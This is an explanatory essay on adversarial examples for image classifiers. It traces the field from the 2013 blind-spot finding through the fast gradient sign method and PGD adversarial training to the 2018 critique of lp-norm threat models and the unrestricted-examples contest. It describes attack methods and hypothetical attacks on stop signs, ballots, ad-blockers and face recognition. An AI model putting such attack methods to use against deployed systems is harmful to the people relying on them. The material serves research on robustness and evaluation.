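# Were small lp-norm perturbations a realistic safety threat model?

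## Small bounded perturbations and why safety researchers studied them, 2013–2017

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known kind is a photograph with a faint pattern added. It looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gets it wrong. From 2013 on, researchers wrote many papers about this case, mostly with a mathematical limit on how much the picture could change. Critics objected that real attackers and real failures do not keep to such a limit. Defenders replied that the limit let researchers measure whether a model behaves correctly on every input in a stated set, an important property that a low average error rate does not guarantee. Much of the disagreement stems from different views of what the limit was for.

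### Images, norms and norm balls

A digital image is a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. An image with n values is a point x in n-dimensional space, and a classifier is a function f that assigns x one of k labels. Two collections of test images recur throughout the dispute. MNIST contains handwritten digits in grey-scale, 28 pixels by 28, so n = 28 × 28 = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels by 32, so n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

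Whoever alters an image adds a list of changes δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) to it, one per value. A norm reduces that list to a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described three in wide use, which together go by the name of lp norms:

- l0 counts the changes that are not zero. For images it gives the number of altered pixels.
- l2 is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
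- l∞ ("l-infinity", or the max norm) is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|).

An lp-bounded perturbation of an image x is a change δ whose lp norm is at most a fixed limit ε (epsilon). The norm ball around x is the set of all images within ε of x.

An l∞ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. If every value changes by the full amount, the l2 size of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is the largest l2 size the limit permits. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, so the l2 size is √3, or about 1.73, but the l∞ size is 1, about thirty times the limit. An l2 limit of 1.74 therefore allows both changes, while the l∞ limit allows only the faint change to the whole image. The choice of norm determines which kinds of changes an attacker can make, and Carlini and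 Wagner declined to say which norm was best because none matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

### The finding of 2013

The search for such changes began as a test of an assumption about neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that people took it for granted that a network which classifies an image correctly will also classify its near neighbours correctly, because a tiny change to a picture does not change what it shows. To check, they took an image x and a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would produce the error:

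minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network of any size, so the researchers approximated the solution. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the wrong label l. This loss is small when the network favours l. They searched over the weight until the network output l.

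The method worked on every network and image tested. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, the network still classified 51% of digits correctly when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable, while designed changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

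Some of the errors also carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Examples built against a network from the first half fooled a network from the second half 5.9% of the time. Scaling the same changes up to a size of 0.1 raised the figure to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. So the errors were not merely an accident of one training run, though most did not transfer at their original size.

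This paper is about "blind spots" and describes no attacker with a motive. It leaves open why a network that does well on new images can fail on images that look identical to them. Other researchers were closer to security. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with concurrent work on gradient-based attacks that was published earlier in 2013.

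### From a curiosity to a metric

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation for why small perturbations can fool a model. Suppose a model scores an image with a weighted sum of its values, w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If each value can change by at most ε, the score increases most when every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε sign(w). The increase is then εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and a limit of 8/255, the increase is about 96 times the average absolute weight, even though each value changes by at most about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size usually changes the score much less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

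Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely out of linear pieces because those are easy to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore put the gradient of the training loss J in the place of the weights, which gave the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. One gradient calculation replaces a long search. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

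This speed made adversarial training practical, which means training a model on the worst perturbations an attack can find at each step. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but generating each one took a lot of computation. The 2014 version gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and on its perturbed copy, and generated fresh copies as the network changed. Error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and error on ordinary digits also fell slightly. Training on random noise of the same size left the adversarial error at 86% or more, so the benefit came from finding the damaging directions.

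The 2014 paper first justified the limit ε by the precision of the input. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. This argument does not justify the limit of 0.25 used for MNIST. There, the paper relied on the fact that each pixel roughly records ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty, so the correct label stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a process that gets labels for new points from a "heuristic labeler", which copies them from nearby images.

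That remark contains the metric the field went on to use. Ideally one would test a classifier on arbitrary inputs, but a person would have to label each one, which Goodfellow called slow and expensive. Inside a suitably chosen norm ball, a perturbed image keeps the original's label, so no one has to label it again. A researcher can run an attack on each test image and report robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly. On this view, the ball's radius, ε, should be as large as possible without changing the true class, and Goodfellow called it a common misconception that the perturbations should be imperceptible.

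He preferred l∞ to l2 for the same reason. Excluding the digit 1, the closest MNIST images of different digits under l2 were a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel had an l2 norm of 4.8, yet it left a 4 clearly recognizable as a 4. An l2 ball large enough to include that noise would therefore also include images of other digits. Under l∞, the closest images of different digits were 0.76 apart, well above the noise's maximum of 0.3.

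In 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow and his two co-authors had intended the 2014 metric as "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy" and had hoped that its solution would generalise to other problems. Goodfellow compared the norm ball to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories. This account is a recollection, written when the metric was already under criticism, and the 2014 paper does not call its problem a toy. But that paper does copy each original example's label to its perturbed version and does not describe a realistic attacker, so the later account fits it reasonably well.

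### Projected gradient descent and the min-max objective

A single gradient step makes a weak opponent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on the fast gradient sign method with a large ε learned to handle that particular step and had no resistance to attacks that took several. Their remedy was to write down the guarantee they wanted and derive the training method from it:

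min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes the loss, and the trainer chooses parameters that keep this maximum low on average. If the loss is small at the worst point in the ball, it is small everywhere in the ball, so no permitted perturbation can fool the network.

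To attack the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD. Applied to CIFAR-10, with values on the 0–255 scale and an l∞ limit of 8, one round of training runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the norm ball around the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
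4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting image, and go on to the next batch.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Without the projection, the attack could leave the ball, because seven moves of size 2 can add up to 14.

Neither half of this has a proof for real networks. The inner problem has many separate peaks, and PGD might climb a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. For the outer problem, the gradient at the worst point is the right one to train on if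 Danskin's theorem applies, but the theorem requires smooth functions and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds here. The adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the trained network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper. The CIFAR-10 figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The same kind of CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on ordinary images after ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered ordinary accuracy. It also required larger networks, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class. All these attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's internals. The accuracies under attack are upper limits because a better attack could lower them, as later happened with many other defences.

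### Security and worst-case reliability

Mądry and colleagues gave two reasons for their work. Classifiers were entering security-critical systems such as autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection, and their errors on adversarial inputs showed that models were "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner".

The first reason was that attackers might exploit these perturbations. Carlini and Wagner warned that adversarial examples could make a self-driving car take unwanted actions, and that a malware classifier fails at its purpose if slightly modified malware can evade it. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) gave the example of a stop sign that a network classifies as a yield sign. They also explained that the attacker needs some constraint, because if someone physically replaces the stop sign with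 a yield sign, "yield" is the correct answer.

The second reason for studying small perturbations applies even without an attacker. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail elsewhere. A test set measures average performance and can easily miss rare failures. Researchers can use an attack algorithm to search for these failures within a norm ball, a small region around an input where the right answer is known.

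The norm ball was used to measure both security and reliability, and the shared mathematics made the two uses easy to confuse, but they depend on different assumptions. As a measure of security, the norm ball has to describe what attackers actually do, and Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that it did not. That objection need not rule it out as a measure of reliability, which depends instead on Goodfellow's hope that whatever makes a network correct throughout the ball will also make it more correct outside.

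This work counted as AI safety chiefly for the second reason. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that funds research on risks from advanced AI, gave $100,000 to Stanford for machine-learning security research by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. It explained the grant without mentioning attackers. It wrote that such research "probes worst-case performance of learned models", and called it a promising approach to ensuring that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises.

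Open Philanthropy gave larger sums to adversarial robustness research "as a means to improve AI safety", a phrase it used for all six of the grants described here. It gave MIT $1.43 million over three years for Mądry's research. It also made three-year grants of $330,000 each to Dawn Song and David Wagner at Berkeley and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, $300,000 to Matthias Hein at Tübingen, and $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras, one of Mądry's co-authors on the 2017 paper, at Stanford. The six grants total just over $3 million. They are good evidence that one safety-minded funder saw the field as a way to improve AI safety, but not that the work would generalise as hoped. Wagner's grant also shows how little the two motives divided researchers in practice, since his 2016 paper with Carlini had justified the research by pointing to attacks on cars and malware filters.

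## The 2018 argument that the standard rules matched no real attacker

By mid-2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against small perturbations, and many justified the work by citing attacks on deployed systems. That July, Gilmer and colleagues, four researchers at Google Brain and one at Princeton, asked whether any real attacker worked this way. They concluded that most defence papers had studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Goodfellow, one of the five, had helped four years earlier to introduce the metric those papers used.

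The criticism applied only to papers that claimed to improve security. Gilmer and colleagues exempted older work on spam filters, malware and network intrusion. They also exempted research that studied small perturbations for other reasons, such as better generalisation.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" used the name "standard rules" for a game in which the attacker receives a random test input, adds a perturbation with an lp norm of at most ε, and wins if the model errs. The paper found these rules in well over fifty other papers, often implied rather than stated. To compare them with real threats, it listed what a threat model has to specify, including whether the attacker wants any error or a particular one, whether the attacker knows the model's internals, and who moves first. The order matters because a defender who moves second can collect the attacker's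 inputs and train on them. The standard rules generally put the defender first, so the model has to withstand attacks that nobody has yet designed. A threat model also has to specify the attacker's action space, meaning the inputs the attacker can submit, and most of the paper's argument was about this.

### What an attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five action spaces, according to who chooses the starting point and what has to be true of the result.

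| Action space | Starting point | Condition on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random input that the attacker did not choose | People cannot tell it from the original | No compelling example |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random input that the attacker did not choose | It still shows the same thing, such as the same person | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
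| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | It seems to people to be a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | It carries a certain content or function | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

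In the boxing example, a pirate streams a fight to people who have not paid, while an automated filter compares the stream with the original. The viewers want to see the fight, so they will put up with odd cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, and pirates were already using such tricks. Someone who posts compromising pictures of another person as harassment has no willing audience, but has similar freedom to alter the images. The victim must remain recognisable, but the altered picture does not have to pass for the original.

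The non-suspicious cases were harder to construct. In one, a television advertisement contains a hidden command to a voice assistant, such as an order to unlock a door. Gilmer and colleagues admitted that this example also has to assume that somebody is in the room listening and that the assistant does not answer aloud. Otherwise the attacker has little reason to disguise the command. Their face-recognition case is more natural. Guards watch an area for odd behaviour but do not know the faces on the banned list, so a banned person can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face.

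They looked for a real product, service or system that fit the first row of the table, and were "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They acknowledged that subtlety helps an attacker, who can more easily deny changes that are hard to see and may go undetected for longer. But a defence that stops only invisible changes still lets the attacker try a visible one or start from a different image.

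The standard rules do not fit even the first row well, because lp norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in every lp norm.

### The scenarios that defence papers cited

Gilmer and colleagues then went through the examples other researchers had used to justify the standard rules, and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation.

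The most common example was the stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down defeats every classifier, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. One well-known attack on real signs used conspicuous stickers, so it hardly followed the standard rules either. Cars also have to cope with signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians with road signs on their shirts. Gilmer and colleagues therefore saw no obvious benefit in a classifier that makes more errors on ordinary signs and fewer on faintly altered ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues later added in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

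At least two defence papers had applied the rules to malware, limiting how many of the classifier's input features the attacker could change. A malware author has no reason to start from a random malicious program or to keep the number of changes low, because the program only has to run and do its damage. There are countless ways to rewrite code so that it still does both, and sophisticated malware authors already encrypted the harmful part and randomised the routine that decrypts it.

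For face recognition, defence papers cited an attack in which someone wears patterned glasses to pass as a person on a list of authorised visitors. If a guard stands at the checkpoint, the attacker has to fool the guard too, and the guard may compare the visitor with the photograph the system retrieves. A good prosthetic mask could fool both, while the glasses fool only the software. If no one checks, the attacker only has to avoid suspicion, and still has no reason to stay inside a norm ball.

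Licence plates are the example that comes closest to justifying a small change, because a driver trying to avoid camera tickets might want the plate to look normal in case the police stop the car for something else. But a misread plate leads at most to a review by a person, who can read a faintly altered plate. Gilmer and colleagues thought a driver would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud, since these also work against human reviewers.

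The last example was a cheque that a cash machine reads as worth more than the written amount. Cheque fraud already happens without machine learning. The machine keeps an image of the cheque, and a bank teller who sees that the image does not match the payment will reverse the transaction. A traditional forgery may go undetected for longer because it shows the false amount to people as well.

These arguments rest on attackers' effort and incentives rather than on experiments, and Gilmer and colleagues described their scenarios as sketches. The arguments are most convincing for stop signs and malware, where the attacker has no human observer to deceive. For plates and cheques, the conclusion depends on somebody reviewing the images. If a bank or a police force stopped reviewing them, a small perturbation would become more useful, though the attacker would still not need one.

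### The test set attack

An attacker can sometimes succeed without altering any input, by submitting ordinary inputs until the model misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues called this the test set attack. It works against any classifier whose error rate on ordinary inputs is above zero, which included every defended model they surveyed.

If the error rate is r, the attacker needs 1/r tries on average. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training erred on 4.8% of unaltered images, so an attacker would need about 21 tries. Their adversarially trained network erred on 12.7%, so an attacker would need about 8. The defence made small-perturbation attacks harder, but it cut the number of tries this simpler attack needs by more than half. Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers with defences that raised the error rate on unaltered images, and argued that one should assume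 any such rise makes a system less secure.

They thought unskilled attackers of this kind were realistic. Twitter users had used everyday objects and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog. An independent review, Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), concluded that the first threat to plan for is an army of internet trolls who try everything.

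The attack becomes much more damaging if the attacker can reuse an error. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considered someone who has m tries, searches until the model makes a mistake, and then submits the same input again and again. The error rate under attack is then

(m − 1/r) / m.

With r = 2% and m = 10,000, the attacker spends about 50 tries on the search and the model gets the remaining 9,950 wrong, for an error rate of about 99.5%. To keep that rate to 5%, the model would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000.

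This formula weakens the comparison between 8 tries and 21. When an attacker has unlimited tries and can reuse errors, both networks fail almost completely, and one network's higher rate of ordinary errors makes little difference. That rate matters when a failed try has serious consequences, such as a website banning an account after one forbidden upload. The attack also works only for someone who does not care which input gets through. Somebody who needs one particular picture to pass a filter gains nothing if the filter gets a different picture wrong.

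### Two attacks on the leading MNIST defence

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had withstood many attacks within its l∞ limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it outside that limit. Their attacker could make changes of any size as long as the digit stayed clearly recognisable.

The first attack left the digit alone and altered the background. A pixel counted as foreground if it lay within two pixels, horizontally and vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7. The attacker could set every other pixel freely. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

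The second attack needed no knowledge of the network's weights, design or training data. The attacker drew a line at a random angle across the image, checked the network's answer, and tried another line if the answer was still correct. The median number of queries before an error was 6.

Raising ε would not have solved the problem. The background changes were so large that a norm ball big enough to include them would also include images of other digits, so the original image's label would not be correct for every image in the ball.

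None of this contradicts what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, since their results covered only changes of up to 0.3. Carlini and colleagues, who included Goodfellow and Mądry, later wrote that an attack outside the stated threat model can be important research but does not break the defence. Gilmer and colleagues were disputing the inference from robustness inside the ball to security in general, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. The experiment does not show whether adversarial training made the network better or worse at handling lines and backgrounds, because they gave no figures for an undefended network under the same two attacks.

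### Goodfellow's dissent

Most of the five authors held that, when nobody knows what an attacker will do, a classifier that misclassifies a larger volume of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow rejected this in a subsection under his own name.

Goodfellow's counterexample was the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack from 2014. The points it produces have zero total volume, just as a line has zero area, yet most undefended models err on them with very high probability. An attacker can calculate such a point directly, so it doesn't matter that a random search would never find one. He thought security depends on how easily attackers can find errors, whether they can repeat them, and whether the same errors work on other models. By that standard, a model with a few predictable errors can be less secure than one with many scattered errors.

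Goodfellow developed his disagreement with his 2018 co-authors in a 2019 paper. He accepted that adversarial training does nothing against an attacker who repeats a known mistake. But he rejected their preferred remedy of lowering error on ordinary inputs, because a patient attacker can exploit any error rate above zero. He recommended research on models that keep changing after deployment, so that an attacker may not be able to exploit the same mistake twice.

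He also described a case where a measure like robust accuracy would be informative. Suppose attackers can test patterned glasses only by walking up to a guarded entrance, where failure may lead to arrest. The share of people who could get in with the right glasses then matters a great deal, since a low share will discourage attempts. If the attackers can buy a copy of the system and test it at home, a low share only makes it harder to recruit someone with a suitable face. The measure's usefulness therefore depends on the consequences of a failed attempt, which the standard rules leave out.

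Goodfellow agreed with his co-authors on the main criticism. In the June 2018 write-up of a lecture, he had already described norm-ball games as "not a current, applied security problem".

### When a defence is worth its cost

Goodfellow wanted researchers to choose between models by estimating how often attackers would be present. Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker, c a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and a its accuracy under attack. Its overall accuracy is

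(1 − p)c + pa.

Suppose a defence lowers c by L percentage points and raises a by G points. It improves overall accuracy if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G).

Suppose an undefended model has 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 5% under attack, while a defended model has 90% and 45%. The defence loses 5 points on ordinary inputs (L) and gains 40 under attack (G), so it raises overall accuracy only if attackers send more than 5/45, or about 11%, of the inputs. If they send 5%, the undefended model is right 90.5% of the time and the defended one 87.8%. If they send 20%, the undefended model is right 77% of the time and the defended one 81%.

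Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a real plot of this kind from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018). It showed results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier's logits are the raw scores it gives the classes before converting them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the logits of an image and its attacked copy. The aim is to make the network treat the two as the same picture, not merely give them the same label. Against white-box attacks with an l∞ limit of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training without the penalty and 0.7% for an ordinarily trained network.

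In the plot, the break-even rate for logit pairing was 7.1%. With a gain of 27.2 points, that implies a loss of about 2 points of ordinary accuracy. Goodfellow cautioned that the figure holds only if all errors are equally harmful and attackers are equally common whichever model is in use, although a weaker model may attract more of them. He also warned that the measured accuracies under attack were upper limits.

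In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye published a better attack in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which they tested on a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The original evaluation had used at most 10 attack steps. With up to 1,000, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attacker got the specific wrong label it wanted 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the original published numbers came from different, unreleased networks.

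In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined another released network, for a smaller version of ImageNet. They cut its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6% by tuning the attack's step size and running the attack from 100 random starting points. Logit pairing did a little better on simpler images. On CIFAR-10, the best network with logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best network that used adversarial training alone. They could not tell whether such gains were real or whether logit pairing had only made the attacker's search harder.

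The 7.1% figure therefore has little value as an estimate, because the break-even rate depends strongly on the quality of the attack. If the defended network really scores 0.6% under attack, the undefended one scores zero, and the loss of ordinary accuracy is still 2 points, the break-even rate rises to about 78%. This calculation is rough because the released network may not be the one behind the plot.

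The rate p in the formula counts only attacks that the defence is designed to stop, so putting a bag over a stop sign does not count. If Gilmer and colleagues were right that real attackers seldom need small perturbations, p is close to zero for most systems, and a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy even slightly is hard to justify on security grounds.

### Later counterexamples and the limits of the argument

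The claim that no compelling example existed came from a search, so someone else could still find one. Four months later, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, gave the example of ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. Ad networks have a financial motive to evade them and can study the classifier freely because it runs on the user's own computer. They have particular advertisements to deliver, so they cannot keep sampling new ones until one escapes. They also want users not to notice any change. Tramèr and colleagues called the usual threat model "entirely appropriate" for this case, and their perturbed images fooled all seven visual detectors they tested.

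In this example, the attacker has a real motive and a fixed starting point, which the stop-sign story lacked. It is less clear whether the altered advertisement must be indistinguishable from the original. Users never see the original, so a visible texture that looked like part of the design might work equally well.

Elections provide a stricter case. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, imagined an attacker who has compromised a company that prints ballots in the United States. The attacker adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the counting machine reads it as filled in. A visible mark could alert the voter, so the attacker has a strong reason to hide it. White-box knowledge is plausible too, because voluntary federal guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks. Even a 5% success rate could change the result of some races.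 *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) set the size of the perturbations by showing printed examples to six US election security experts, who judged which ones were undetectable.

The ballot attack is still hypothetical. Mahmood and colleagues tested common classifiers rather than the software of any real counting machine, and printing and scanning destroyed much of the signal. The attack is nevertheless close to what Gilmer and colleagues had looked for, so their finding now holds for most proposed targets but not all.

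In another reply, Carlini and colleagues agreed that the lp threat model was "highly limited" and did not perfectly match real threats, but they still defended the standard rules. They argued that a model which fails against bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is correct wherever the realistic attacker can make every change in the norm ball and others besides. In those settings, robustness inside the ball is necessary for security but not sufficient, as the MNIST attacks had shown. The reply gives no reason to accept more errors on ordinary inputs in exchange for this robustness while easier attacks still work.

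Gilmer and colleagues accepted that research on small perturbations could have value outside security. They wrote that the mistakes an optimising attacker finds are "still just errors and are worth removing if possible", and suggested that researchers present defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning, not security. Goodfellow added in a footnote that such basic research might have implications for security later. Most of the paper therefore does not undermine the case for studying worst-case reliability. One observation could weaken that case, however: the best defences had worked by optimising the lp metric directly, and Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the benefits did not seem to generalise to other threat models.

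"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" recommended that researchers who still wanted to claim a security benefit start from at least one real system and the attacks that people actually make on it. For attackers who must preserve content, it suggested training a model on some kinds of harmless change, such as particular distortions, and testing it on kinds left out of training. It also pointed out that the best protection may lie outside the classifier. For example, a voice assistant can notify its owner of every command, and a phone can measure the depth of a face as well as photograph it.

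Such work requires knowledge of a particular system, while work under the standard rules does not. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the paper, suggested that this was part of the rules' appeal, since one short equation defines the problem and people can work on it without domain knowledge. Researchers did eventually use the wider set of action spaces. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know and can do, credits Gilmer and colleagues with first defining the action space for adversarial examples and describes the extension to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs as recent.

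## The 2018 proposal to let attackers submit any image, and what became of it

In September 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues criticised the standard rules, six researchers proposed a contest with no limit on how far an attacker could move from an existing image. Five of them, including Goodfellow and Carlini, worked at Google Brain, and the sixth, Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set the goal of building classifiers that "never make confident mistakes", whether the cause was an attacker or an accident. One example was a car's vision system that concludes with high confidence that nobody is in front of the car when somebody is. The goal was therefore closer to worst-case reliability than to the defence of any particular product.

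An unrestricted adversarial example is any input whose correct label is clear to people and which the model gets wrong. Four months earlier, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, had put this formally. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label people would give image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. The unrestricted examples are

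{x in O : f(x) ≠ o(x)}.

A perturbation-based example must also lie within ε of a test image x′ that has the same true label and that the classifier gets right, so that f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x). This condition makes the set of examples much smaller, but it also lets the researcher know o(x) without anyone having to look at x and decide.

Brown and colleagues estimated how much smaller the set is. They treated an ImageNet picture as 229² pixels with 256 possible values each, and let an attacker with an l∞ limit of 16 reach about 32 of those values per pixel. The norm balls around all 40,152 test images then contain at most

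40,152 × (32/256)^(229²)

of all possible images. This comes to about one in 10^47,354, although the paper printed one in 10^4,494. Either figure exaggerates what the standard rules miss, because nearly all the other images are meaningless noise.

### Rules for a game without a norm ball

The contest task was to decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Brown and colleagues chose it because people can answer reliably for almost any photograph and ordinary machine learning can get a perfect score on clean test images, but a program to do it would be hard to write by hand. Attackers could use any method to produce a picture. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) suggested photographing birds, rendering them with 3D software, editing images together or generating new ones with a model.

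At least three people would judge each submission, and it would be rejected unless every judge was certain of the answer and confident that no other judge would disagree. This protected defenders from losing to a picture whose label was a matter of opinion. The bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and it could not be a toy or a painting. These rules narrowed what "any image" meant by excluding, for example, a bird half-hidden by a branch. Defenders could appeal against a label, and a review board would recheck every rejected attack before paying out the main prize.

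A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and only a wrong answer counted as a mistake. Under the standard rules, a model faces slightly altered versions of familiar images, so expecting an answer every time is reasonable. An attacker who can submit any image can find a strange but perfectly clear picture unlike anything in the training data, and in that case abstaining and requesting help might be sensible. But a model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the rules required correct answers on 80% of a set of clean images and allowed abstention on the other 20%. A defender might still try to build a model that recognised images from that set and abstained on everything else, so the organisers kept the set secret and reserved the right to run more tests.

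Allowing models to abstain makes the contest easier for defenders than some real tasks. An attacker who wants a delivery robot to stop, or a filter to send a picture to an overworked human reviewer, may succeed if the model abstains.

Attackers would get the model's weights and its source code, including the training code. Brown and colleagues wanted models that had no confident mistakes, and secrecy would only have made mistakes harder to find. This access also let attackers search on their own computers and submit only their successes, one of which would be enough to break the defence. Suppose a model makes a confident mistake on one bird photograph in 100,000. The rules required a model to process at least one image a minute on a single graphics chip. Even at the slowest speed allowed, an attacker with one chip would find a mistake in about 69 days on average. This kind of search is the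 test set attack of Gilmer and colleagues.

Finally, the organisers planned to pay people to search for attacks in place of an algorithm. Projected gradient descent can search a norm ball for the worst point, but no known algorithm can search every clear picture of a bird. The organisers would "stake" promising defences by offering a small prize to whoever broke one. Half of the total prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days after staking, and the other half to attackers. Each team was limited to ten attacks per day because people had to judge the images.

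### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted evidence that somebody could beat a few fixed attacks. They chose three:

- SPSA, which estimates the gradient by querying the model with slightly different images, and then makes a small l∞-bounded perturbation.
- The Boundary attack, which sees only the model's decisions and moves along the border between the two answers to find a small change in l2 distance.
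- A spatial attack, which tries a grid of rotations and shifts.

The project's GitHub page has a scoreboard for the bird-or-bicycle task. It lists the percentage of correct answers at 80% coverage, meaning a model may abstain on one image in five. "Common corruptions" are changes, such as noise and blur, that are not aimed at a particular model.

| Entry | Date | Clean images | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
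|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain baseline, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Google Brain baseline, trained on extra bird and bicycle images | October 2018 | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| TRADES, by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
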